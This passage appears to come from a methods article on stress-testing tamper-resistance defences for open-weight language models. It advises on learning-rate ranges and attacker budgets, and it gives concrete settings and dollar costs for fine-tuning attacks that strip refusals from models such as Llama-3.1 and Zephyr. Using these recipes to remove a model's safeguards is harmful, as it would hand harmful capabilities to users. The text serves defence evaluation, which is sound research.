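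The learning rate that performs best in short trials may be too high for a long run. Anecdotal evidence from Thinking Machines on short LoRA runs suggests this. A cautious experimenter would split the compute budget for long runs between the best short-run rate and the next lower one. Each trial also needs a warmup and decay that fit its length.

### Where the range should end

At the lowest learning rate in the range, training should barely reduce the loss on the attacker's data, and the model should refuse about as often as before. This lower limit depends on the length of the run, because a rate that has no effect in 500 steps may have a large effect in 10,000. The experimenter should therefore check it with the longest run the attacker's budget allows.

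A model may keep refusing after an attack because the defence is strong or because the learning rate is too low. To tell which, the experimenter should also attack an undefended copy at the same rate.

At the highest learning rate, the model should fail the capability constraint with every seed. The experimenter should retry with a longer warmup before accepting that rate as the end of the range, because a longer warmup alone made some failed attacks on TAR succeed.

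If the most harmful model that still passes the constraint was trained at the highest or lowest learning rate tested, the experimenter needs to extend the range in that direction, for example by a factor of three, and repeat until the models trained at the new rates are less harmful or fail the constraint.

Glarou and Jaggi did such a search on models trained with Muon, using rates of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$, $2 \times 10^{-3}$, $5 \times 10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. The 521-million-parameter DETER model reached parity fastest at $2 \times 10^{-3}$, and the rates on either side were slower or never reached it. If the grid had stopped at $10^{-3}$, the model would have seemed harder to attack than it was. For the largest DETER model, the best rate was $10^{-3}$ with two orderings of the data and $2 \times 10^{-3}$ with the third, so a range that is wide enough for one ordering may be too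 narrow for another.

An automatic search like TamperBench's concentrates its trials near settings that have already worked, so it may hardly test the ends of the learning-rate range. It should therefore be supplemented with a few runs at the highest and lowest rates, which take little compute and help show whether the search stopped too early.

A higher learning rate costs nothing, so if the best result comes at the highest rate tested, the experimenter should have tested higher ones. Steps, examples and epochs are different because the attacker's budget limits them. If the most harmful model used every step the attacker could afford, the range was right. But the $100 budget is a judgement, so one run at double the length is useful for showing how much the conclusion depends on it.

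### The strongest claim a tested range permits

The same reasoning works in reverse for someone reading a finished experiment. The range that the researchers tested determines how strong a claim the results can support. A claim that fits its range can follow this template:

> An [actor] with [budget per run], trying [number] configurations across [range], [could/could not] raise [harm score] above [threshold] while keeping [capability score] above [threshold].

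TamperBench's strongest claim is that an attacker with 1,350 examples could raise the StrongREJECT score of each of 21 open models above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of the model's MMLU-Pro score. To do this, the attacker would run 40 trials of each of eight fine-tuning attacks, with learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and step limits of up to 1,024, plus one run of an input attack.

The search budget in this claim is 320 fine-tuning runs per model, not 40, because the 0.74 figure takes the best result from all the attacks. On an eight-billion-parameter model at $2.98 an hour, the 320 runs would cost at most about $1,400, even if each took 1,024 steps on maximum-length examples. Searching one attack would cost at most $178, and full fine-tuning alone reached an average of 0.82, so a cheaper search would often be enough.

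Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary 30-trial searches on two larger models, using LoRA and only 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. These results show that models of this size can be vulnerable, but two models are too few to establish that all of them are.

The claim also has to specify the judge. The 0.74 threshold is based on GPT-4o-mini's scores. When Hossain and colleagues switched to a smaller model fine-tuned to give StrongREJECT scores, the average score after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.76 to 0.65 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Zloczower and colleagues also used a fine-tuned judge, so their final score of 0.528 for undefended Llama-3.1 doesn't mean their attack was weaker than TamperBench's.

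The experiment by Zloczower and colleagues strongly supports the claim that an attacker with 9,000 harmful examples, 3,375 LoRA steps and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ could make Llama-3.1 almost as harmful with any of six defences as without one. Each run would cost less than $2. A single seed is enough to support this claim, because further attempts could only help the attacker.

The weak claim concerns VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed low in three LoRA runs, one at each learning rate. All three used the same seed and dataset, with the examples shuffled once and repeated in that order every epoch, so they didn't test whether another order would make the attack work better. The model kept most of its capability even at the highest rate, which suggests that the sweep should have included higher rates. An attacker with $100 could afford more than 50 runs of this length. The results therefore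 show that VAA resisted these three attacks, but not that it protects Zephyr against attackers with that budget.

Glarou and Jaggi searched the learning rate more carefully, but every model eventually matched an unfiltered model's PubMed loss, so their result supports only the claim that DETER delays an attacker. In models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, an attacker needed 3 to 20 times as many PubMed tokens to reach that loss with DETER as with document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi also limit their conclusion to the attacks and model sizes they tested.

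Attacks remain cheap even with DETER. On the largest model, 2.09 million tokens take about 43 seconds of GPU time, which costs under four cents at $2.98 an hour, compared with about a fifth of a cent for the filtered model. Even if the GPU ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the longer attack would cost less than 40 cents.
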